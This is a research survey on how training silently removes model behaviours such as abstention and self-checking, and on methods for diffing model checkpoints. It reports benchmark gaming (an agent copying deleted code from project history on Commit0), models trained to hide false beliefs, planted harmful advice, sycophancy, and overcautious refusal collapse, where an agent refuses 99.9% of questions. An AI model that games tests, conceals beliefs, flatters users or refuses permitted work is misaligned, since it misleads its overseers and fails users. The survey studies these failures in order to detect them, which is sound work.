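An investigator who already knows which behaviour might disappear can measure it directly, before and after training. Abstention suits this kind of experiment because people want a model to indicate when a question has no answer, but a reward for correct answers gives no credit for doing so. The investigator can also track abstention easily by putting the same unanswerable questions to every checkpoint and counting how many each one declines.

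### Why guessing pays

Developers often train models on maths and coding problems with known answers. In the simplest scoring scheme, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, so "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. The table compares the average reward for guessing and for abstaining under this scheme and two alternatives.

| Scoring rule | Guess with a 20% chance of being right | Guess with a 60% chance of being right | "I don't know" |
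|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer earns 1, anything else 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| The same, but "I don't know" earns 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The same as the first, but a wrong answer loses 1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the first rule, guessing is better than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. If abstaining scores r points and a wrong answer scores zero, abstaining is better only when the chance of being right is below r. If a wrong answer loses w points and abstaining scores zero, abstaining is better when that chance is below w/(1 + w), which is one half when w is 1.

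Training under the first rule therefore discourages abstention on every hard problem that the model sometimes solves. If the training data contain no unanswerable problems, nothing offsets this, and the model can learn to guess even on questions that nobody could answer.

### Refusal rates before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this effect in four small open models. They trained each one by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They counted refusals on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 maths word problems, 1,032 factual questions (such as where all aliens are located), and 246 competition problems they had made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a number.

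Refusals fell in every model on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The models did not refuse especially often even before training, when their average refusal rates were between 0 and about 20%. After training, most rates were close to zero.

The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which the model earned the point only by refusing. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions each model refused after ordinary training and after training with this mixture.

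| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

The smallest model needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems before it refused reliably. Accuracy on solvable maths problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, but by up to 10 on one set of 40 problems. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more. When half the problems in the mixture were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

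The rise on factual questions is harder to interpret because that set contained only unanswerable questions, and all the tests of ordinary accuracy were in maths. A model that had learned to refuse factual questions in general would also have scored close to 99%.

### Abstention at each stage of training

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, covered many more kinds of question. They combined 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorted them into six groups:

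- the answer is unknown
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the context lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

One question asks how much medicine to give a dog, and includes the prescribed dose in milligrams per kilogram but not her weight. A language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

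To find out when abstention changes during training, researchers tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. In the first stage the model imitates example answers, in the second it learns from people's preferences between answers, and in the third it earns rewards for answers that a program can verify. For most kinds of question, abstention improved during the first two stages and fell after the third. For questions with a missing detail, however, it dropped sharply in the first stage, perhaps because the example answers included few such questions. An investigator who compared only the first and last models could have missed the later fall, because earlier gains would have offset it.

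Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were 24% worse at abstaining on average, and they were worse even in maths and science, where their accuracy had improved. When a question lacked a detail needed to answer it, they often invented one. Allowing one of them up to eight times as much reasoning raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse.

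The models retained some ability to abstain. They often expressed doubt in their working but then gave a definite answer, and a system prompt describing when to abstain made them abstain more often. In Thede and colleagues' terms, at least part of the loss was a change in the models' default behaviour.

Most evidence from 2026 also suggests that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared reasoning models with matched non-reasoning models and listed miscalibrated refusal among the regressions, whether developers had used imitation, reinforcement learning or distillation. Yin, Sha and colleagues, in *The Reasoning Trap*, found that strengthening reasoning through reinforcement learning made models more likely to invent tool use when no suitable tool was available. But *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks questions about videos,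 reports that reasoning improved abstention by 4 to 13 percentage points in one pair of Gemini models and reduced it in a pair from another family. The effect therefore seems to depend on how developers train the reasoning.

Measured losses in abstention also depend on how abstention is defined. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, asked 27 models about items added to Minecraft after the period covered by the models' reference documents. Thirteen of the models could run with reasoning on or off, using the same weights. When the models had no documents to search, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of the thirteen and raised it in none. Many of the lost abstentions became denials, such as a statement that copper horse armour, a real item, does not exist. Thakur and colleagues counted these denials as failures because the models had no evidence that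 the items didn't exist. The result changed when they counted denials as abstentions.

### Repairs that teach a model to refuse too much

A small reward for refusing, the simple repair that the payoff table suggests, can teach a model to refuse almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tried this with a 7-billion-parameter agent that searches Wikipedia to answer questions. The agent reached 49% accuracy without the reward, but with a reward of just 0.05 it learned to refuse 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly.

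Given the rewards in the table, the agent should have refused only when its chance of being right was below 5%. Zhang and colleagues point out that refusing is much easier than a search with several steps, so the agent drifts towards refusing. The training method may also have magnified the reward for refusing. It compares several attempts at the same question, subtracts their average reward from each, and divides by their standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts are wrong and one is a refusal, the refusal scores √7, or about 2.6, after this scaling, whether it earned 0.05 points or a full point. Early in training, when the agent is often wrong, even a tiny reward could push it strongly towards refusing.

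The collapse did not happen when the agent first learned to search by imitating a stronger model. The table shows the effects of several repairs.

| Repair | Refused | Correct, out of all questions | Correct, out of those it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 for refusing | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| Fixed reward of 0.8 for refusing | 44.1% | 42.6% | 74.7% |
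| 30% unanswerable questions in training | 1.8% | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| Reward that depends on the question | 19.2% | 52.9% | 66.2% |

Adding unanswerable questions had worked well for Shi and colleagues but did almost nothing here. The same 30% mixture caused an agent that had not learned to search first to refuse 52% of questions and lowered its accuracy from 47% to 31%. A fix that works for one model may therefore fail in another or make it refuse too often.

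The repair in the last row bases the reward for refusing a question on p, the estimated share of attempts at that question that the agent got right before it learned to abstain. The basic reward is 1 − p^0.2, which is about 0.13 for a question the agent used to get right half the time and about 0.45 for one it got right 5% of the time. The reward falls if the agent starts to refuse more often than expected. This repair did better than the fixed reward of 0.2 on both measures of correctness.

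Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) discourage excessive refusal in another way. In *Abstain-R1*, they subtract a point when the model refuses a solvable problem. The model earns 0.3 points for refusing an unsolvable one and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing. They report better abstention and strong performance on answerable questions.

Thakur and colleagues tested this model and two others tuned for abstention on their Minecraft questions. All three admitted missing knowledge more often than the models they came from, but attempted fewer answerable questions. In one of them, Trust-Align 3B, correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Other models in the study already had roughly the same combinations of caution and helpfulness, so tuning had moved these three along the existing trade-off without improving it.

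Zhang and colleagues' best repair improved on the trade-off that fixed rewards produced, but they tested it on the kinds of question they had used in training. The Minecraft questions, by contrast, were unlike anything the three tuned models had trained on. A team that repairs abstention should therefore also measure refusals on answerable questions, including questions on subjects the repair did not cover.

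### What shorter reasoning leaves out

Reasoning models often recheck their work by repeating a calculation or trying a second method. These checks are redundant, like the hospital robot's sign reader. Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers train models to reason briefly, and a company can also reduce the reasoning effort of a product it has already released.

Suppose a reward gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0001 points for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes. A 500-token recheck then lowers the reward by 0.05, so it raises the average reward only if it corrects more than 5% of answers. A recheck that corrects one in fifty answers would lower the average reward, even if users would happily wait for it.

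Several experiments show that training can reduce how often models recheck their work. *PACE* (2026) followed a model on competition problems as training shortened its reasoning. The share of steps that reflected on earlier work fell from 18.5% to 13.6%, and the share that verified a result fell from 14.0% to 9.8%. *ConPress* (2026) describes a different training method that reduced verification and exploration but left the density of planning about the same. Accuracy largely held up. In *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), words such as "wait" and "check" became rarer after training, and "therefore" became more common. These counts don't measure how many of the missing checks would have caught an error.

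An average score can hide a loss on one test. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a small model trained with a penalty based on the total length of its reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, its reasoning shrank from 4,777 tokens to 1,534 and its accuracy fell from 83.4% to 79.5%. Its average score over six tests rose slightly, from 42.3% to 42.6%, so a team watching only the average would have missed the loss. Another version of the training, which also scored individual steps and adjusted the penalty for each one, reached 86.5% on MATH-500 with 1,597 tokens. Because this reasoning was almost as short, the loss seems to have come from how the first version shortened the reasoning.

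### How much of the reasoning was needed?

*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) measured which parts of the reasoning disappeared by interrupting a model every 2,048 tokens and making it answer immediately. Lorup called an answer fixed from the first interruption after which every forced answer matched the final one. In Qwen3.5-9B, 54% of the reasoning on a set of hard problems came after that point, and 64% on a broader set.

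Lorup then made a briefer version, mainly by training the model on its own shortest correct solutions. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the brief version scored 82.0% on 8,983 problems, compared with 82.2% for the original, and used a third fewer tokens. On the two sets where Lorup had identified when the answer became fixed, 86% of the reduction in reasoning came after that point.

The original hit the token limit on 213 of the 1,276 hard problems, compared with 93 for the brief version. When Lorup let the unfinished attempts continue to about 80,000 tokens, the brief version solved 25 fewer hard problems than the original (95% confidence interval 1 to 49). Most of the difference was in competition maths. This loss did not show up in the standard test because the limit stopped the original before its extra reasoning could help.

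Lorup's measure can also only be applied in hindsight. It counts a recheck that confirms a right answer as unnecessary because the answer was already settled, but nobody can tell which steps will prove unnecessary while the model is still working. When Lorup stopped the original model as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy on hard problems fell by 9.2 percentage points, because the model often revised its early answers. Fault injection would test the checks more directly. An investigator could insert a wrong step into the reasoning of both versions and compare how often each one corrects it.

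The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a disagreement about how much rechecking helps. Some researchers argue that it keeps reasoning from collapsing, while others find it superficial. One line of work in the survey suggests that rechecking rarely changes a model's final answer, but that training on examples of it improves the model's first attempts. If so, removing those examples from the training data could do harm, even though removing the same steps from a finished answer would not.

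*Know When to Stop* (2026) found that repeated calculations and self-contradictions were more common in wrong solutions than in right ones of similar length. This doesn't show that rechecking causes errors, because errors could also prompt rechecking. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 solutions from 15 models and found that training for reasoning had increased self-correction, although this was not among the behaviours most closely associated with right answers.

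### Shorter reasoning with better abstention

Brevity can also go together with more caution. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, noticed that models facing an unanswerable question often spotted the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on. They designed a reward to discourage this:

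reward = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n.

Here a is 1 if the model answers or abstains correctly and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If that sentence is the 10th of 40, the model loses 0.375 points. If no sentence mentions missing information, there is no deduction.

Across four models, this reward shortened the reasoning by 44% and improved abstention by 14.7% on average, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 percentage points. Many of the deleted steps were evidently not needed for abstention.

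The experiment does not show that shorter reasoning caused the improvement. Abstention also improved when Tsvilodub and colleagues trained the models with a reward for correctness alone, which hardly changed the length of their reasoning on unanswerable questions. On most of the AbstentionBench questions, the three smaller models' average abstention rate was 69% before training, 77% after training with the efficiency reward, and 85% after training with the correctness reward. About 60% of the problems in every version of the training were unanswerable, and each version rewarded the model for abstaining on them. Rewarding abstention therefore probably caused most of the improvement. An ordinary length penalty, added to the correctness reward, also improved abstention but cut accuracy on answerable questions by about 9 percentage points.

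When the training objective does not include abstention, shortening a model's reasoning affects abstention differently from model to model. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models before and after a form of reinforcement learning that controls the length of their reasoning. One 1.5-billion-parameter model recognised 51.0% of unanswerable questions before this training and 34.6% after it. In the larger Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 75.8% to 79.0%.

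### Losses that are not on the list

After shortening, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B handled safely fell from 68.8% to 58.8%. Zeng and colleagues found this loss because they had decided to test harmful requests as well as unanswerable questions. A team that tested only unanswerable questions would have concluded that shortening made the model slightly more careful.

Like experiments with planted losses, these experiments give no information about a behaviour that nobody named, such as warning users before deleting a file. To find such a loss, an investigator has to compare the checkpoints without deciding beforehand which behaviour to measure.

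## Comparing model checkpoints without knowing what to look for

A team can compare two checkpoints by their outputs or by their activations, the numbers each model computes while producing an output. Outputs are easier to collect and read, so teams usually start with them when they don't know which behaviours may have been lost.

### Answers that change while the average holds

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before training and 70 afterwards. It may have kept the same 70, or it may have lost 10 and gained 10 others. The average is the same either way, but an investigator who compares the versions question by question can sort each question into one of four groups:

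| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | Kept | Lost |
| **Wrong before** | Gained | Never had |

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the questions that models stopped answering correctly after training (losses) and those they started answering correctly (gains). They covered nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, using 12 public tests. In one case, instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) barely changed the overall score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, but after an adjustment for lucky guesses, the model had lost 8.9% of the questions and gained 8.6%. On two tests about sport and films it lost 16.6% and gained 2.8%, while in maths it lost 6.2% and gained 17.5%.

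Most of the training methods caused low to moderate losses. The worst case was a Llama model trained further on maths, which lost 28.8% of the questions and gained 4.2%.

Some transitions are only noise. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses the other 400 at random on every run. It scores about 70% each time, but between two runs about 75 questions go from right to wrong (400 × 1/4 × 3/4) and about 75 go from wrong to right. The adjustment that Harmon and colleagues use would remove only 30 of those 75 apparent losses. It multiplies the share of lucky guesses before training (10%) by the overall error rate afterwards (30%), which would be correct only if the guessed questions were no harder for the new version than the rest.

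Real models probably guess less randomly than this. Further training seems to have hardly changed one model, which showed losses of 1.3% and gains of 1.4%. An investigator can measure the noise directly by running the old version twice and counting the transitions between the two runs.

A model that starts getting a question wrong may still know the answer. Some models trained on code put their answers inside a program, where the scoring software had trouble finding them, and others gave a number when the instructions asked for a letter. The coding models' losses looked large when the prompt contained only the question, and much smaller when it also contained worked examples. These format failures are measurement errors in a study of knowledge, but they matter in a search for implicit behaviours because a model that no longer answers in the requested form can break the software that reads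 its answers.

Counting transitions detects losses as readily as gains. It works only on questions that somebody has already written and that have known right answers.

### The prime numbers that GPT-4 seemed to forget

In July 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4 had almost stopped recognising prime numbers. They asked its March and June versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

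All 500 numbers were prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tested composite numbers, and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". This change in the default answer looked like a collapse in accuracy because the test set contained only primes. On a set of only composites, the same update would have looked like a huge improvement.

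The original researchers later added composite numbers to the test and still reported a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%, so a smaller loss may have been real. But a model that gave the same answer every time would score about 50% on the new test. When a comparison shows hundreds of losses and almost no gains, the investigator should check whether all the questions have the same right answer. Tests of abstention that contain only unanswerable questions have the same weakness.

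### How many transcripts a comparison needs

Most implicit behaviours have no correct answers to score against, so the investigator has to compare the two versions' outputs. A *two-sample test* assesses whether two sets of outputs could plausibly have come from the same source. The investigator chooses a measure of difference, such as the gap in average length, and calculates it for the two sets. They then pool the outputs, split them at random into two new sets and measure the gap again, repeating the random split at least a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the splits produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

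A *kernel* two-sample test doesn't need a named property such as length. It uses a function that scores how similar any two outputs are, and calculates

(average similarity within the old set) + (average similarity within the new set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

The result is close to zero if the two versions write alike. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) point out in *Hodoscope* that a test like this produces a single number, from which we can tell that two sets differ but not where. Almost any training changes something, even if only punctuation, so knowing that two checkpoints differ rarely helps much.

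If the investigator can recognise the behaviour in a transcript, a standard formula gives the number of transcripts needed. Suppose the old version warns the user in 2% of transcripts and the new version in 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting this fall at 5% significance, the investigator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

transcripts from each version. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. Samples of this size would contain about 46 warnings from the old version and 23 from the new one. With only 1,000 transcripts from each, the chance of detecting the fall would be about 45%.

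| Change in the behaviour | Transcripts needed from each version |
|---|---|
| From 2% to none | about 400 |
| From 2% to 1% | about 2,300 |
| From 2% to 1%, when testing 100 behaviours | about 5,500 |
| From 0.2% to 0.1% | about 23,500 |

The third row is the most relevant to an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. At 5% significance, chance alone would make about five of 100 unchanged behaviours look changed, so the calculation uses a stricter threshold of 0.05% for each behaviour. Alternatively, the investigator can use one set of transcripts to find candidate differences and a fresh set to test the few that look important.

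Giving both versions the same prompts can help too. If the warning depended only on the prompt, and the new version had dropped half the warnings and added none, about 800 prompts would be enough to detect the loss.

### Letting a language model propose the differences

Nobody can read thousands of pairs of answers, but a language model can. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a pipeline that needs only the two models' outputs:

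1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots.
2. A language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences.
3. A program groups similar differences, ignoring which model each one favours.
4. A language model sums up each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers".
5. The program assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the differences in the group pointed to, and drops the group if that share is below 65%.
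6. A judge model checks each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, without knowing which model it should favour.

The last step measures frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of new prompts on which the judge saw the behaviour in either answer. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the judge picked the predicted model, so guessing would score 50%.

Kempf and colleagues compared this pipeline with one that used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features. That method passes both sets of answers through a third model and compares how often each feature appears. Both methods were similarly accurate overall, but the autoencoder tended to find details such as punctuation, while the language model described broader behaviour.

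Both methods found changes that Google had not documented between the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview. A manual check confirmed that the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing formatted equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The language model also detected that the stable version wrote in continuous prose more often, a difference that a user who liked such prose would regard as a loss in the preview.

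This pipeline treats the two models alike, so it can find losses as well as additions. It found both in two experiments meant to test for planted additions. One used a Qwen model that researchers had trained to give risky financial advice. The pipeline found the harmful advice, with 100% accuracy and a frequency of 3.4%, and also found that the model's answers had become much shorter. Their average length had dropped from 496 tokens to 68.

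The other experiment used a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption, though both showed that the trained model gave shorter and less detailed answers. The assumption appeared when the researchers asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it. Even on those 57, the judges found it in less than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between the trained model and the original.

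The prompts therefore limit what such a pipeline can find. Ordinary conversations contain few requests to delete a file, for example, so they would seldom reveal that a model had stopped asking for confirmation. The third step can also miss rare losses. If warnings fell from 2% to 1% of answers, only about ten of the 1,000 pairs would show the loss, and the program might not identify them as a group.

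Kempf and colleagues can score the hypotheses a method produces, but they cannot count the real differences it misses. They know about the missed gender assumption only because someone had planted it.

### Comparing what agents do

An agent's final answer may look the same after an update even though it reached the answer differently. Hodoscope, the tool built by Zhong and colleagues, therefore compares individual actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A language model summarises each action and its likely purpose in about 20 words, leaving out names specific to the project. A program then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together, and calculates for each point

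(density of the target group's actions) − (average density of the other groups' actions).

Areas with a high value show what the target group does unusually often. A person looks at examples from these areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

One test used Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code deleted from a software project. Hodoscope showed that one model, MiniMax-M2.5, browsed the project's history unusually often. The history still contained the deleted code, and the model was copying it. When the benchmark's maintainers closed this loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12 points.

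Zhong and colleagues then measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read to reach the first confirmed problem:

| Test | Hodoscope's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Copying deleted code in Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| Cheating on unsolvable coding tasks | 4 | 91 |
| Finding published fixes in SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

This reduces the reading by a factor of 6 to 23. The figures apply to problems concentrated in one group. Hodoscope has little advantage when every group behaves equally badly, and a problem that occurs in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster.

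All three problems were things an agent did, which the ranking is suited to finding. It lists only the target group's own actions, so if a new version of a coding agent has stopped running the tests before it finishes, the missing test runs cannot appear. The map does show where the target group is under-represented, and an investigator can also make the old version the target, so that running the tests becomes something the target does unusually often. A change in the order of actions would still be hard to see, because the tool summarises actions one at a time.

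### Comparing token probabilities

A behaviour can become less likely without disappearing from the sampled outputs. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores directly. With their recommended settings, their method

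1. gives both versions the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary texts,
2. subtracts the old version's logits from the new version's at each position,
3. notes the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at that position, and
4. lists the 100 tokens that it noted most often over all 30,000 positions.

The texts do not need to be related to the training. For example, a model that has learned false facts about baking may give the word "cake" a higher score even in text about other subjects.

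A harder test used a Llama model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models score highly, and then trained to hide them. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Diff Mining's list included tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. With multilingual text, the method also found a belief about colour words in Spanish that it had missed with English text.

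That success rate is probably inflated, because the researchers already had a list of beliefs to match the tokens against. An auditor without the list might guess something from "chocolate" but very little from "Tech" or "math", which also counted as matches. The tokens can suggest which questions to ask the model.

Diff Mining in this form lists only tokens whose scores rose, so it finds only additions. If a model had stopped admitting ignorance, the scores of words such as "unknown" and "unfortunately" would presumably have fallen, and the method would not list them. An investigator could reverse the subtraction to list the tokens that fell most, but Kocher and colleagues do not report trying this, so their results don't show how well it works. The method also requires both versions to use the same tokens, and it requires access to their logits, which users of a released product often lack.

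### Looking inside with a crosscoder

A loss may leave traces inside a model that none of the investigator's prompts bring out. Each layer of a language model computes thousands of numbers for every token, called *activations*, which are almost impossible to read directly. A *crosscoder* is a small network that learns to describe the activations of two models using one shared list of *features*, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept. It works as follows:

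1. The investigator runs the same text through both models and records their activations at a middle layer.
2. The crosscoder converts each pair of activations into one long list of feature strengths, keeps only the strongest (typically a few hundred per token) and sets the rest to zero.
3. It tries to rebuild each model's activations by adding up the remaining features. Every feature has two vectors for this purpose, one for each model.
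4. Training adjusts the crosscoder until the rebuilt activations are close to the real ones.
5. The investigator compares the lengths of each feature's two vectors.

The comparison uses the ratio

R = (length in the old version) / (length in the old version + length in the new version).

A feature with a length of 2 in both the old and new versions has a ratio of 0.5, so both use it equally. A feature with a length of 2 in the old version and 0.1 in the new one has a ratio of 0.95, so it is nearly exclusive to the old version and may belong to a lost behaviour. New features have ratios near 0.

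To learn what a feature represents, the investigator reads the texts that activate it most strongly. The investigator then tests the feature by *steering*, which means adding its vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. If subtracting the feature makes the old version stop giving warnings, the feature probably helps to produce them.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used this approach on models from different companies. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features because they help reconstruct both models' activations at once, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some features for each model alone. They found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in a Qwen model and one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model.

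A crosscoder comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model also found an unexpected feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening the feature made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When the feature was weakened, the model tried to reproduce protected works, though it mostly made up the text. The DeepSeek model had no such behaviour. A company that replaced GPT-OSS-20B with the DeepSeek model would lose this safeguard, and the crosscoder would have found the difference without anyone specifying the behaviour first.

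Two checkpoints of the same model are harder to compare because they share almost everything, and training gives a crosscoder little reward for describing a small difference. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a training term that rewards describing the difference between the two sets of activations, and prevented shared features from contributing to that description. They tested the method on ten models with planted behaviours, such as false beliefs, harmful advice and a preference for cats. It found a relevant feature in all ten, while the next-best crosscoder did so in six.

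In models that had learned to give harmful advice, the method also found a feature for refusing requests. Strengthening this feature made the models refuse harmless questions, and weakening it made them answer dangerous ones. The method can therefore detect changes in a safeguard as well as behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model.

However, it can miss features that training has removed. For each model, the researchers selected only the three features at the end of the ratio scale where the planted additions appeared, and a removed feature should appear at the other end. They report that features outside their selection had no effect on behaviour, but all ten planted behaviours were additions.

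### Features that only look exclusive

A feature can look exclusive to one model because of how the crosscoder was trained. Training for early crosscoders penalised the total strength of the features they used. Minder and colleagues identified two errors that this penalty causes, and Kassem and colleagues cite that work as their reason for avoiding it. One error is shrinkage, in which the penalty pushes a weak feature's vector towards zero in one of the models. The other is decoupling, in which the crosscoder describes one shared concept with two features, one for each model.

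Both errors could make an investigator report a loss that never happened. Shrinkage makes a weakened behaviour look as if it has gone, and decoupling makes an unchanged behaviour look like one deletion and one addition. Keeping a fixed number of features, as in the steps above, reduces these errors.

Another problem with reserving features for each model is that the crosscoder will fill them however similar the models are. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this with artificial data containing 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. Their design found more of these exclusive concepts than the alternatives did, but it usually also produced more false positives. Some false positives were shared concepts, and others matched no concept. They say that in the real models, most of the features marked as exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

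The features a crosscoder learns also depend partly on chance. Three crosscoders trained on Qwen and Llama with different random seeds all learned a feature for the Communist Party's positions, but only two learned one for American exceptionalism. The method also struggled in early experiments that compared a model with its own fine-tuned version, the comparison that most searches for silent removal require.

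An investigator can estimate the false alarm rate by training a crosscoder on two identical copies of the old version, where any feature that seems exclusive to one copy must be an artefact. When Kassem and colleagues did this with Delta-Crosscoder, the ratios all fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring for identical models but is weaker evidence about checkpoints with thousands of harmless differences, so the investigator should also repeat the training with several seeds and steer the features that keep appearing.

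### Testing these methods on removals

Researchers validated most of these methods by finding something that training had added. The exception is MNEME, which Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reviving Your MNEME*. They trained three small models to forget knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, a process called *unlearning*, then looked for other subjects the models had become worse at as a side effect.

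They trained a crosscoder on general web text, without using the unlearning data. A language model described the features that had changed and gave each one a subject label, such as "religion". They then compared these labels with the subjects where the models' MMLU scores had dropped. They report 92% to 98% accuracy, depending on the model, against 47% for random choices. (The abstract gives a maximum of 95%.) The crosscoder's vectors also became shorter as the models forgot more, which fits the idea that training was suppressing features. Retraining on the texts that most strongly activated the affected features partly reversed the damage.

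This is the best evidence here that a crosscoder can find collateral losses when researchers don't specify where to look. However, the losses were in knowledge, and a benchmark already covered them. Deliberate unlearning also acts directly on the activations that a crosscoder analyses, so it probably leaves a clearer trace than the gradual loss of a habit that no reward maintained.

Researchers could turn existing tests for added behaviours into tests for removed ones by treating the model with the planted behaviour as the old version and the model it came from as the new one. This swap should make little difference to the language-model pipeline or an ordinary crosscoder, which treat both versions alike. Diff Mining, Hodoscope's ranking and Delta-Crosscoder's feature selection would miss the removal unless the researcher reversed them too.

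Swapped tests might still be too easy. Kocher and colleagues cite an earlier argument that narrow fine-tuning leaves unrealistically obvious traces, and they made their own tests harder by mixing in up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. A realistic test of removal would similarly involve training a habit out of a model, such as asking before deleting a file, during a large and mostly unrelated update, then giving both checkpoints to an investigator who doesn't know which habit is missing.

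## Losses found only after release

Users are often the first to notice a lost behaviour, but they may not know that the company changed anything, and after an update they usually can't compare the old version with the new one. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an account of such a loss, explaining why their tests missed it before release.

### The GPT-4o update that agreed too readily

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. By 27 April the company had seen the problem in early usage and feedback, so it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The next day it began moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

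This fault is usually called *sycophancy*, and it can be seen as the loss of the model's readiness to disagree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the loss to the rewards used in training. The company uses several reward signals at once, which rate answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

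To see how harmless changes can combine this way, suppose the primary signal gives 0.8 to an answer that corrects the user and 0.6 to one that agrees, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Reward for correcting | Reward for agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each shift 20% of the weight towards signals that favour agreement, training still favours the correction with either change alone, but favours agreement with both. A team that tested the changes separately would therefore find nothing wrong.

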